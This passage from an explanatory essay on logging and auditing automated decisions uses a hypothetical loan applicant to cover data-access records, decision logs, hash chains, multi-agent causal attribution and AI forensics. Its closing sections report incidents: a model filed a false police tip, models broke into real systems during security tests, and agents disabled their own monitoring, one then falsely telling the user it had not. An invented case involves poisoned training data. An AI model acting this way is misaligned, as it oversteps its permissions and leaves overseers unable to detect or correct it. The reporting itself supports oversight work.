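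A system can also use information it never read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information passes through as such systems work on it: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. An access record covers retrieval well. If the lender's model inferred from Ana's shopping that she was about to lose her job, the record would list the purchases but not the inference. If the system stored that inference and used it again a year later, a record kept only at the original database would show no new reading.

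### Tracing an output back to the training data

Researchers have developed methods to reconnect a model's output with the examples that shaped it. The basic idea is a comparison between two models:

influence of example i = output of the model trained on all the data − output of the model trained without example i

Suppose Ana's lender retrains its formula without one earlier borrower, and the deduction for each missed payment falls from 40 to 39.95 while the rest of the formula stays the same. Ana has two missed payments on file, so her score rises from 310 to 310.1. That borrower's influence on her score is −0.1, far too little to change the decision.

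Groups of examples can matter much more than single ones. If 300 earlier borrowers had been wrongly marked as defaulters, and leaving them all out cut the deduction to 25, Ana would score 300 + 160 − 50 − 70 = 340. The lender would then approve her, even with the other person's missed payment still on her file. Neither her own data nor an explanation of the formula would reveal this second kind of error. But someone has to suspect the right 300 files before testing them. In complicated models, a group's influence may also differ from the sum of its members' influences.

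A lender can retrain a small scoring model as often as it likes, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for each document in its training data. Developers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, a statistical technique that uses the finished model to estimate how its output would have changed if an example had carried slightly less weight. These estimates are less reliable for large neural networks. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can differ by more than the effect of removing one example.

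Another approach is to search the training text for passages that match a model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches within seconds for the institute's own language models. If a model wrote that a debt ratio of 35 "leaves little room for another instalment", such a search might find the phrase on a bank's advice page. That would suggest where the wording came from, but it would not show that the model would have approved Ana if the page had been missing from its training data. The search also requires the full training text, which most commercial providers do not share, so a lender that rents a model usually cannot run it.

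These methods narrow the gap for developers looking for bad training data, and for an oversight body with access to both the model and the data. They help an affected person much less. A list of the hundred past borrowers who most influenced Ana's score would disclose their finances to her, and she couldn't check whether their records were right. The record of what the lender read about her is still the part she can best check.

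### Do access records expose staff?

Bank clerks and nurses may reasonably object to a system that gives their names to every customer or patient whose file they open, because some of those people will be angry and most of the access will be routine. *Pankki S* addresses this objection by giving people the dates and purposes of access by default, and names only in special circumstances.

The objection has less force against automated decisions, because a scoring system has no privacy to protect. Ana's record would have revealed the mistake without naming any employee. Where people do read the files, an organisation could replace each name with a fixed code. If the same employee had opened a customer's file twelve times, as a prying neighbour or former partner might, the customer would see this and could ask the regulator to identify the employee. This seems consistent with the CJEU's advice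 to choose, where possible, ways of sharing information that do not infringe other people's rights.

Access records can also expose the people they are meant to protect. An entry from a psychiatric clinic or a debt adviser is revealing even if it contains no medical or financial details. Tähismaa reports that Estonians will be able to see entries for three years, so anyone who gets into a person's account could learn a lot about their recent life from the list of institutions alone.

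### Do they give people a false sense of control?

Pakosta describes the data tracker as a way for people to keep a check on the state. It shows people that an official has read their file, but does not let them prevent it. Under the Estonian bill, queries made in a criminal investigation would appear only after the restriction ended. This exception is sensible, but it means the list may be incomplete at any given time.

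A detailed record can be too long to read. Ana spotted the wrong date of birth in a table with four rows, but the hypothetical lender with 500 facts about each applicant would produce hundreds of rows for a single application, and few people would read them all. Suleyman and Laurie expected this problem in hospitals, where they thought some patients might prefer a summary or a trusted intermediary. But a summary can leave out the one field that matters. *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a research topic proposed at the University of Tartu, suggests that the tracker may not show which data fields an institution queried. If Ana's record had that limitation, it would have shown her only that the lender consulted the credit bureau, which she already knew.

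It would also be unfair to make Ana responsible for catching the lender's mistakes. Many people will never open their records, and those most vulnerable to a wrong decision may be the least likely to. A lender that stores the date of birth attached to each item can automatically compare it with the applicant's before calculating a score. Ana would still need access to the record to find errors only she can recognise, such as a debt listed under her own name and date of birth but which she has already repaid.

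## Why keep a step-by-step log of each decision, and what must it contain?

The data-access record showed Ana that her lender had read another person's missed payment, but not what the lender did with it. A decision log would record that. The main reason to write the log during the decision is that the evidence changes afterwards.

Suppose the lender refuses Ana a loan in March, and in September she asks why. By then the credit bureau has removed the stray missed payment from her file, and the lender has raised its cut-off from 340 to 360. An employee recalculates her score, gets 350, and tells her in good faith that the refusal was correct. But in March she needed only 340, so with a correct file she would have received the loan. To discover this, he would need the figures and the cut-off that the lender used in March.

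Asking whoever made the decision is no safer. A loan officer who has read hundreds of files since March may work out a plausible reason from the file and sincerely mistake it for a memory. Language models are no more reliable, as Hao and colleagues found when they asked models about their own omissions. A log entry written in March could also be wrong, but the lender had less reason to slant it before anyone had complained. Ana can also compare it with whatever the lender tells her later.

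### From audit trails to the "ethical black box"

US states were already automating welfare decisions in the 2000s. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how programmers changed the rules, often unintentionally, when they translated them into code. Colorado's system asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars. It also violated state and federal law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Neither Colorado's system nor a similar one in Texas recorded the facts and rules behind each step, so a family that lost its benefits could not find out which rule the computer had applied.

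Citron proposed that every such system produce an audit trail. It would contain the facts of the case, the names of the people who recorded them, and the rule the system applied in each "mini-decision" leading to the result. One mini-decision in Ana's case was that a debt under a different date of birth belonged to her. Agencies could use the trail to give people real reasons, and courts could use it to review what officials had entered. Citron also hoped that hearing officers would be less inclined to assume the computer was right if they had specific findings to examine. Without a trail, a claimant might need an expert witness to show the software was faulty, and courts would probably consider that too expensive.

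Citron expected audit trails to cost something to develop but little to run. She still wanted them to be compulsory, because a contractor trying to save money would be tempted to leave them out. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which looks back on these benefit systems, cites the lack of audit trails as one reason people found it hard to challenge the decisions.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, because investigators would need one to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield gives an example of a log entry. If a small wheeled robot turned left by 40 degrees, the recorder could store a code for "turn left", the number 40 and the reason "avoid obstacle right", alongside readings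 from the motors and sensors. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not interfere with the robot.

### Is a refused loan like a plane crash?

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) report in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* that larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958 and that modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. The comparison between a flight recorder and a robot's log works well for robots that injure people. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a mock investigation of a robot that fails to call for help when its elderly owner collapses at home. Investigators from outside the project would compare the robot's data with written statements from a neighbour and a paramedic.

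A wrongly refused loan is harder to notice than a plane crash and leaves much less to investigate. Ana's refusal looks like any other. If her lender refuses 20,000 people a year, 200 of them because of somebody else's debts, all 20,000 log entries will show a score below the cut-off. Someone therefore has to search the log for mistakes without waiting for an obvious sign that something went wrong. The lender that made the mistake also keeps the log and answers the complaint, and an independent investigator is unlikely to get involved.

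These differences affect how long a log should keep its entries. The recorder in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. That is sensible if investigators mainly need the moments before a crash. But a lender with room for 10,000 entries that made 500 decisions a day would overwrite Ana's entry after 20 days, perhaps before she had thought of complaining.

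The draft standard also gives each entry a checksum, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. The type it uses can reveal accidental damage but is not secure against deliberate rewriting, which a lender has months to do. The robot's decision and the reason for it are optional fields, so a manufacturer could comply by recording little more than dates and times, which would not help someone contesting a decision.

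*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that recording the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot had decided wrongly. This is plausible for a program that follows readable rules. A neural network's intermediate values, however, would mean little even to experts, so investigators would learn more from the inputs, the output and what people did with the output.

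### Ana's log entry

To let someone check the refusal, the lender's entry would need at least the following fields.

| Field | Ana's entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 3 March 2026, 10:02:14 |
| Input and source | Income of 32; Ana's application form |
| Input and source | Missed payment, phone contract; credit bureau file, born 4 May 1991 |
| Input and source | Missed payment, credit card; credit bureau file, born 19 August 1978 |
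| Input and source | Debt ratio of 35; credit bureau file, born 4 May 1991 |
| Model version | 2.3: 300 + 5 × income − 40 × missed payments − 2 × debt ratio |
| Settings | Count missed payments from the past three years |
| Output | 310 |
| Threshold | 340 |
| Rule applied | Refuse any applicant who scores below the threshold |
| Human action and reason | None |
| Notice sent | Letter of 4 March: "Your credit score was too low" |

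The sources matter, as they do in the access record, because an entry that read only "missed payments: 2" would hide the mistake. The version number is useful only if the lender also keeps a working copy of that version. Settings need their own field because they can change the result even when the model stays the same. A language model's settings would include its instructions and how much randomness the lender allowed. The lender could also store the model's written reasoning, but only as evidence of what the model wrote.

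The output, threshold and rule have separate fields because the model produces the score, while people at the lender choose the threshold and decide what happens when a score crosses it. If Pasquale's hypothetical lender logged only the final result, its refusal would seem to come from the models alone, when it also depended on a company policy that let one model's result override the other four.

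If an employee had reviewed the decision to refuse Ana, the log entry should identify the employee and show when they opened and closed the file, what they changed and why. An employee who confirmed the refusal four seconds after opening the file probably did not consider the decision. Citron suggested that software could require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor.

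But the same timestamps would let a manager rank employees by speed. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 47 per cent said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Ana's lender could replace employees' names with codes, as with access records, and could also forbid managers to use the log in performance reviews.

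### Rerunning the decision

With this entry, the employee who answers Ana in September can repeat the March decision. He should first run it with nothing changed:

300 + (5 × 32) − (40 × 2) − (2 × 35) = 310

The result matches the logged score. If it did not, the log would be missing something, and he could not rely on any further test. He then removes the credit card payment and leaves everything else as it was:

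300 + (5 × 32) − (40 × 1) − (2 × 35) = 350

The lender would have approved Ana, because the cut-off in March was 340. A what-if test on its current system would have given the same score but wrongly shown a rejection, because the cut-off is now 360.

A rerun can also show that a mistake made no difference. If Ana's debt ratio had been 41, her corrected score would have been 338, and the lender would still have refused her. The lender would have to correct her file, but she could not claim that she was refused the loan because of the error.

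The lender could use the same method to help people who never complained. It could find every refusal that involved a mismatched date of birth, rerun each one without the mismatched item, and write to the applicants whose result changed. This would work even if nobody can interpret the model, although a language model would need many runs for each test.

### How a published format compares

In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reviewed more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. None covered the model, the rules, human oversight and the links between systems together, so Solozobov designed one that does. Its fields form six groups: inputs, logic, links to other systems, quality indicators, human overrides, and the time and integrity of the record.

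Most of Ana's entry would fit into this format, which also has a field that her entry lacks for references to earlier decisions by other systems. If the credit bureau's computer had matched the stranger's credit card to Ana, a reference to that match would lead an investigator to the origin of the mistake. But the format has no field for the notice sent to the affected person, so an investigator who relied on it could not compare what the lender told Ana with what its system had done.

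Only ten fields are compulsory in every record. For Ana, they would contain identifying and technical details, the lender's refusal at 10:02:14 on 3 March, and the fact that nobody overrode the system. They would not include her missed payments or the cut-off, so nobody could rerun the decision. Solozobov intends these minimal records for systems that decide very quickly, and each takes up about 200 to 500 bytes. Fuller records take up an estimated 2 to 5 kilobytes, or 5 to 20 if they cover everything. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Solozobov recommends at least the 2-to-5-kilobyte version.

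Storage is a weak reason to leave out Ana's inputs. Even at 20 kilobytes each, a million decisions a year would need only 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Solozobov considers full records infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions a second, a rate at which the same records would fill more than 170 terabytes a day. Solozobov calculated this limit from published tests of other systems and has not yet measured the new format in use.

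Privacy is a more serious objection. A log gathers sensitive facts in one place, and Ana's entry includes a stranger's debt and date of birth. The logging software can also create a risk. Chappidi and colleagues mention a flaw in Log4j, a popular logging tool, that was discovered in 2021 and exposed many of the systems that depended on it.

Solozobov's format therefore replaces personal inputs with hashes by default. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. An auditor who had Ana's original data could use the hashes to confirm that the lender had used them. An auditor with only the hashes could not recover the data, so could not rerun the decision. For inputs that auditors may need to reconstruct, Solozobov recommends encryption, with a trusted party holding a key. Encryption would suit Ana's lender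 better, and it is also safer for simple facts such as the number of missed payments. Someone could discover a hashed number by hashing 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched, unless the lender had mixed in a secret value.

A common format for these logs may be coming. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, had reached its final draft, but that neither it nor its European counterpart was complete.

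### How a hash chain exposes changes

A dishonest lender might edit Ana's log entry after she complained. If it deleted the credit card payment and raised her debt ratio from 35 to 55, her score would still be 310 (300 + 160 − 40 − 110). A rerun would reproduce the logged score, so it would not reveal the edit. The log therefore has to be tamper-evident, meaning that someone can detect later changes.

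One way to achieve this is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint calculated partly from the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H stands for the program that calculates the hash. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the applicant's debt ratio, and keeps the last two digits. The entry before Ana's has the fingerprint 25, and her debt ratio is 35. The sum is 3 × 25 + 35 = 110, so her fingerprint is 10.

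| Entry | Debt ratio | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if Ana's debt ratio becomes 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | – | 25 | 25 |
| 48,213 (Ana) | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| 48,214 | 28 | 58 | 18 |
| 48,215 | 41 | 15 | 95 |

If the lender changes only Ana's debt ratio, her entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 10. If the lender also changes that fingerprint to 30, the next entry no longer matches its own fingerprint, which was calculated using the 10. The lender has to recalculate every later fingerprint to make the log consistent again.

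But a computer can do that quickly, and the altered log then passes every internal check. The only sign is that the latest fingerprint is 95 instead of 15, which nobody will notice unless someone outside the lender has kept the 15. The lender should therefore send its latest fingerprint, perhaps every evening, to an outsider such as a regulator or an auditor, who would not need any applicant's data. The lender could still rewrite anything it logged after the last fingerprint it sent.

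The toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible fingerprints and covers one figure per entry. A real chain covers the whole entry and can use a method such as the widely used SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, so the lender has no practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails and changing files on a person's computer. The agents cannot alter the log, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could edit the stored data and rebuild the fingerprints. Ana's lender would have that control over its own machines, so it would need an outside witness to offer the chain as proof of its honesty.

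Zhang uses a variant called a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 other fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. If a regulator held the final fingerprint, Ana could check that the entry her lender showed her was in the log without seeing anyone else's entry.

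### Deletion, false entries and missing entries

A log that nobody can change unnoticed may conflict with a person's right to have her data deleted. Deleting Ana's entry would break the chain. Solozobov proposes encrypting each person's data with a separate key. When the lender destroys Ana's key, her data become unreadable, but the fingerprints still match because the encrypted text remains in place.

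Nobody could rerun the decision after that, so the lender should keep the key for as long as Ana could contest the refusal. Deleting data too early can harm the people the deletion is meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. The deletion protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

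Under Solozobov's format, the lender corrects an entry by leaving the original unchanged and adding a new one that refers to it. If Ana's complaint succeeded, the log would contain the refusal, the mistake and the later approval, in that order. The lender could add its letter to her in the same way, since it sends the letter after the decision.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it. If the lender had recorded a false debt ratio of 55 from the start, every fingerprint would match. It also cannot rule out the blind spots that Suleyman and Laurie feared in DeepMind's ledger. Numbering the entries consecutively would expose a removed entry, but not a phone call in which an employee told an applicant not to bother applying. Zhang's log has a similar limit, because the claim that it is complete assumes that the recording program works as intended.

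To test for false or missing entries, an investigator needs evidence that the lender does not control. The credit bureau's records should show a request for Ana's file at about 10:02 on 3 March. The lender could also print the entry number on every refusal letter. An applicant whose letter had no number, or had the number of somebody else's entry, would then have evidence that something was wrong with the log.

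### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Staff may also work differently once they know what goes into the log. Chappidi and colleagues call the wider effects of this record-keeping "accountability capture", adapting an idea Philip Agre published in 1993. Agre observed that an organisation has to divide work into units a computer can track, and that people then adjust their work to the tracking.

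For example, some companies used employees' entry badges to check whether they came to the office. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", or going in just long enough to register their badge. Amazon then began to require visits of at least two hours. Its records became more detailed, but they still measured time in the building, not whether anyone had done useful work there.

The field for human reasons could develop in the same way at Ana's lender. If employees had to choose a reason from a list, they might learn which one raised the fewest questions. An inspector with thousands of entries to review might count how many had a reason, because that is easier than judging whether the reasons were good. Conversations with applicants, which the log has no field for, would get less attention than before.

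Of the survey's 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said that staff had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and one described colleagues who altered large numbers of records to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues recruited the respondents online and asked about record-keeping in general, so the figures do not show how common these problems are among lenders.

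A hash chain would expose the colleagues who changed their records and then changed them back. But employees who knew about the chain could enter the convenient figure from the start. Solozobov concedes that the new format could also become a ritual, in which an organisation fills in every field and nobody uses the results.

Regular use is probably the best protection. Ana's lender could choose 50 refused applicants at random each month and ask them to confirm the inputs in their log entries. If 200 of its 20,000 yearly refusals involved somebody else's debts, the sample would include about six of them a year on average, even if none of those applicants had complained.

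## When many steps lead to a decision, can a log show which one caused it?

Ana's log entry was short because her lender reached its decision in one calculation on its own computers. An AI agent might take dozens of steps to reach the same decision. Suppose the lender gives her application to an agent built on a language model rented from a provider. The agent plans the work, requests her file from the credit bureau, and sends her payslips to a document-reading service run by another company. Then it passes everything to a second agent, run by yet another company, which searches a fraud database and returns a risk rating. The lender's agent recommends a refusal, and a program sends the letter.

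The lender would have the messages its agent sent and received. The bureau would know which file it had returned, and only the third company would know what its agent had found in the fraud database. Each log could be complete without anyone having a record of the whole decision.

### Where audit frameworks break

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) asked how much of the evidence in the six-part logging format would be available from different kinds of system without extra recording tools.

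| System | Parts fully available | Parts partly available | Parts unavailable | Share fully available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Learned model combined with written rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Learned model with a human reviewer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Several agents working together | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |

Solozobov gives three reasons for the zero. First, the format is designed for a decision made at one point, but agents split a task into smaller ones, assign them and combine the results. Second, each agent keeps its own notes in its own format, often without a shared case number, and may discard them when it finishes. Third, it becomes unclear who is responsible. The lender's agent has nominal authority over Ana's case but no access to how the third company's agent arrived at its rating. That agent has no information about how much the lender relies on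 the rating.

The zero means that none of the six parts is fully available by default when groups of agents delegate freely. Logging agents is still possible, and the zero does not apply to a single agent with a fixed set of steps. Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits on its actions, the checks it ran and the tasks it passed on, with identifiers that link each task to the one before. This would make four of the six parts partly available. An agent's own account of its reasons would not be enough, so the record would also need independent evidence, such as the output of a program that checked a spending limit.

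The proposal depends on other companies' cooperation. If the lender's agent sends a question to another company's model, the lender cannot make that company reveal how the model produced its answer. Solozobov reached these conclusions by analysis and has not tested them on live systems.

In the table, a learned model combined with written rules scores higher than one combined with a human reviewer, because the rules leave behind explicit thresholds and triggers. The lender could, on its own, let agents gather the information but keep a written rule for the final decision, which would make at least the last step easy to reconstruct.

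### Sequence and cause

Even if all the companies cooperated, a full timeline would show only that the search for Ana's file came before the refusal. So did many other steps, some of which made no difference. To find the cause, an investigator can change one step and see whether the result changes, as the lender's employee did when he removed the credit card payment from Ana's score. With an agent, however, the later steps may also come out differently because language models choose their words partly by chance.

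Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses an artificial chain of four steps to show how this can mislead an investigator. The original consists only of zeros and ones, but it could represent a very careless agent handling Ana's application:

1. The agent picks one of two letter templates at random.
2. It finds two credit files under Ana's name and picks one at random. Her own file counts as 0 and the stranger's as 1.
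3. It picks one of two page layouts at random.
4. A rating tool reads the chosen file. Nine times in ten it reports the file's value, and otherwise it reports the opposite.

The result is a risk score:

risk = 0.5 × file + 0.5 × rating

In the actual run, the agent picked the stranger's file and the tool reported a 1, so Ana's risk was 1. The template and the layout cannot affect the risk, and the choice of file is the decisive step.

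One way to measure a step's effect is to redo it, run all the later steps afresh, and compare the average result with what actually happened:

effect with new randomness = E[Y | step redone, later steps use new randomness] − y

Here y is the actual risk, Y is the risk in a rerun, and E means the average over many reruns. If the investigator redoes the choice of file, the agent picks Ana's own file half the time, so the average risk is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redoing the choice of template also gives −0.50, because the agent then has to choose the file again. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so the investigator could not separate them by doing more reruns.

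The other measure keeps the original randomness in the later steps:

effect with original randomness = E[Y | step redone, later steps use their original randomness] − y

A computer makes a random choice by drawing a number, here between 0 and 1. The rating tool reports the file's true value if it draws a number below 0.9, and in the actual run it drew 0.77. The investigator reuses that number and the one that determined the choice of file. Redoing the template now changes nothing, because the agent picks the stranger's file again. Redoing the choice of file still brings the average risk down to 0.5.

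| Step | Role | Effect with new randomness | Effect with original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Template | Inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Credit file | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Layout | Inert | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Rating tool | Carries out the rating | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The second measure is clearly better, but it can fail too. In about one run in ten (9.74 per cent of 20,000 simulated runs), the tool's number is 0.9 or higher and the tool reports the opposite of what is in the file. The stranger's file then gives a risk of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and Ana's own file gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Changing the file doesn't change the risk, so the decisive step scores 0, just like the template. But the file still had an effect, because if the investigator freezes the tool's report and redoes only the choice of file, the average risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

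The two effects cancel exactly only because the file and the rating have equal weight. Mahale chose those weights as the worst case for the second measure. After such a run, the lender could truthfully tell Ana that the right file would have given her the same risk score. It would be false to tell her that the file had played no part in the score.

Running the chain many times with each file would still show that the wrong file usually matters, since the average risk is 0.05 with Ana's own file and 0.95 with the stranger's. It would not show whether the file mattered in the one decision Ana wants to contest.

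A step can also score zero because its output never changed when it was redone, in which case the score doesn't show whether the step mattered. A fixed rule, such as refusing everyone below 340, gives the same answer each time it is redone with the same input, so its effect is always zero by both measures, however important the rule is. Mahale therefore recommends reporting both a step's effect and how often its output changed.

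Investigators can also disagree about what they are looking for. An earlier method picks the last step that still had a measurable effect, and in 60 simulated runs it always picked the rating tool. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness picked the credit file in 52 of those runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the earlier method identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other identifies the step whose own action made the difference. The second is more useful for Ana because it traces the decision to the credit file, which was the wrong one.

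### What the log must keep for a rerun

To redo the choice of file while keeping everything else the same, the investigator needs to know the order of the steps, what each one received and returned, and which step used which output. Many monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct this sequence, but not enough to rerun it.

The log must also let investigators recover the random number behind each choice, and that number must depend on the step, not on how many numbers the system has already drawn. Suppose the agent takes its numbers in order from a single list. In the rerun it receives Ana's own file and makes one extra search, which uses up a number. Every later step then gets a different number than it did originally, and the investigator unknowingly ends up using the first measure again. Mahale notes that tying the numbers to the steps takes no extra work when developers design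 a system but is impossible to add afterwards.

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and drawing one. Mahale also requires the log to keep these probabilities, so that an investigator can match the original and the rerun much more closely. This is the most demanding of Mahale's requirements. A rerun is still possible without it, but the results are less precise.

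The log has to identify the software and hardware as well as the model version. Switching off the random choice of words does not guarantee identical answers, because the calculations can vary slightly with how busy the server is. In a test Mahale cites, running the same prompt 1,000 times with that setting produced 80 different answers. The lender should therefore start by repeating the decision several times with nothing changed, and ignore any effect smaller than the variation it finds.

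Because the agent uses outside tools, the log also needs a copy of what each tool returned at the time, such as the credit bureau's file from March. It should state which tools are safe to use again, because a rerun must not send Ana a second refusal or move her money. The rule that turns the steps into a decision should be fixed and should not use a language model, because variation in the rule would make the effects of the other steps harder to identify, which is another reason to keep a written rule at the end. If several companies are involved, they need a common case number and a list of who holds which part of the record.

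Mahale also designed a test on a live system but did not run it, because no suitable regulated system was available. The test would have checked whether the steps that monitoring tools display most prominently, such as those that take longest or produce the most text, are the ones that caused the decision. The four-step chain proves that a log can point to the wrong step, but it is not known how often this happens in real lending systems. No provider has yet tried to meet the full list of requirements.

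### When a complete log cannot support a legal finding

A court may only need to know whether a particular event happened, not what caused it, and even an intact log may not settle that. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers two agents at one company. The first is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The law forbids confidential information from reaching the traders. The log shows that the first agent read the documents and the second sent a message, both with permission, but it doesn't show whether the message contained anything from the documents.

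Janssen argues that a log can settle such a question only if it connects the recorded events to the relevant legal categories, for example by marking the documents as confidential. The log must also record the relationship on which the answer depends, which here is whether the message's content came from the documents.

| Legal question | What a plain log may show | What it would also need |
|---|---|---|
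| Did protected data leave the organisation's control? | A system sent something | Whether the content was protected and the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The system acted | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did the barrier between the two agents hold? | One agent read and the other sent | Whether the message drew on what the first agent had read |
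| Was an agent's authority valid? | The agent used a permission | Whether the permission covered this action and was in force at that moment |

Ana's log entry has the second of these gaps. The entry under human action is "None", which could mean that an employee looked at her case and decided not to step in, or that the letter went out before anybody could. The difference matters if the lender claims that a person supervised the decision.

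Investigators cannot settle a question from a log alone if the log omits a fact the answer depends on. This argument may seem close to a truism, but it is useful to designers, who can list the legal questions in advance and check whether their log would record the facts needed to answer them. Investigators can sometimes find a missing fact elsewhere, for instance by asking the employee. That is harder with agents, whose later accounts of their own decisions are unreliable.

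Janssen limits the claim to yes-or-no questions about particular events, so it does not cover whether a system is fair. A log can meet both conditions and still be false, because someone could mislabel the documents. Janssen plans to give experts the same cases with three kinds of record and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has not yet reported results.

### One incident, three investigators

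Who conducts an investigation also affects what it can establish. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how to investigate an AI system after an incident so that the findings would stand up in court or before a regulator. In the paper's invented case, a financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

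| Investigator | What it can examine | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider ("white-box" access) | The model, its training data and its settings | A link between the behaviour and tampered training examples | High |
| Advice firm ("grey-box" access) | Prompts, logs, stored documents and records of tool use | A suspicious stored document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the safety checks ran as configured | Medium |
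| Outside regulator ("black-box" access) | Inputs, outputs and whatever the others hand over | The assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way, for unknown reasons | Low |

Ana's lender would be in the same position as the firm. It could reconstruct what its agent read and did, but if the fault lay in the rented model, only the provider could find it, and the provider has an obvious stake in the result. An investigator's level of access depends only on what it can obtain, so a regulator that could compel the provider to hand over its training data would no longer be limited to guessing from outputs.

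Timing also matters, because some evidence disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it vanishes, so that investigators know what to collect first. The contents of the chips running the model may be overwritten between requests. The full text given to the model, including any documents it retrieved, is usually lost unless the deployer logs it. Logs last longer, and the model and its training data last longest. But the model and training data usually belong to the provider, and the people who first notice the harm can seldom access them.

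In the invented case, the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so the regulator cannot test the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. Without that link, Ana's lender would have to take the provider's word that the model it reran in September was the one it had used in March.

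The procedure is a first draft and has not been validated on real investigations. The confidence levels come from a case written by the people who proposed the procedure. Even the provider's methods yield indications more than proof, and an investigator with full access to a large model may still be unable to establish why it acted as it did.

### Logs need readers

An incident reported in October 2026 shows how long a record can go unnoticed. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's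 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website had kept a record of the submission all along, but nothing about it led anyone to recognise that it came from an AI model.

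Reading the records of many agents is a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

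The wider search found all four cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a model from the same company did the second reading, and any blind spot it shared with the models under review could have made it miss further cases. And the gap in the first search was found because records were being prepared for an outsider.

Automatic monitors can help, but they often track averages. Solozobov points out that such monitors can miss errors that leave the overall statistics unchanged. If a credit bureau moves a missed payment from one applicant's file to another's, as in Ana's case, the average number of missed payments stays the same and the lender's monitor doesn't detect the error.

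### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A reader of a log can find only what was recorded in it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents in which agents at OpenAI interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring component while moving a program, to match a model version of the code, and then falsely told the user that it had not.

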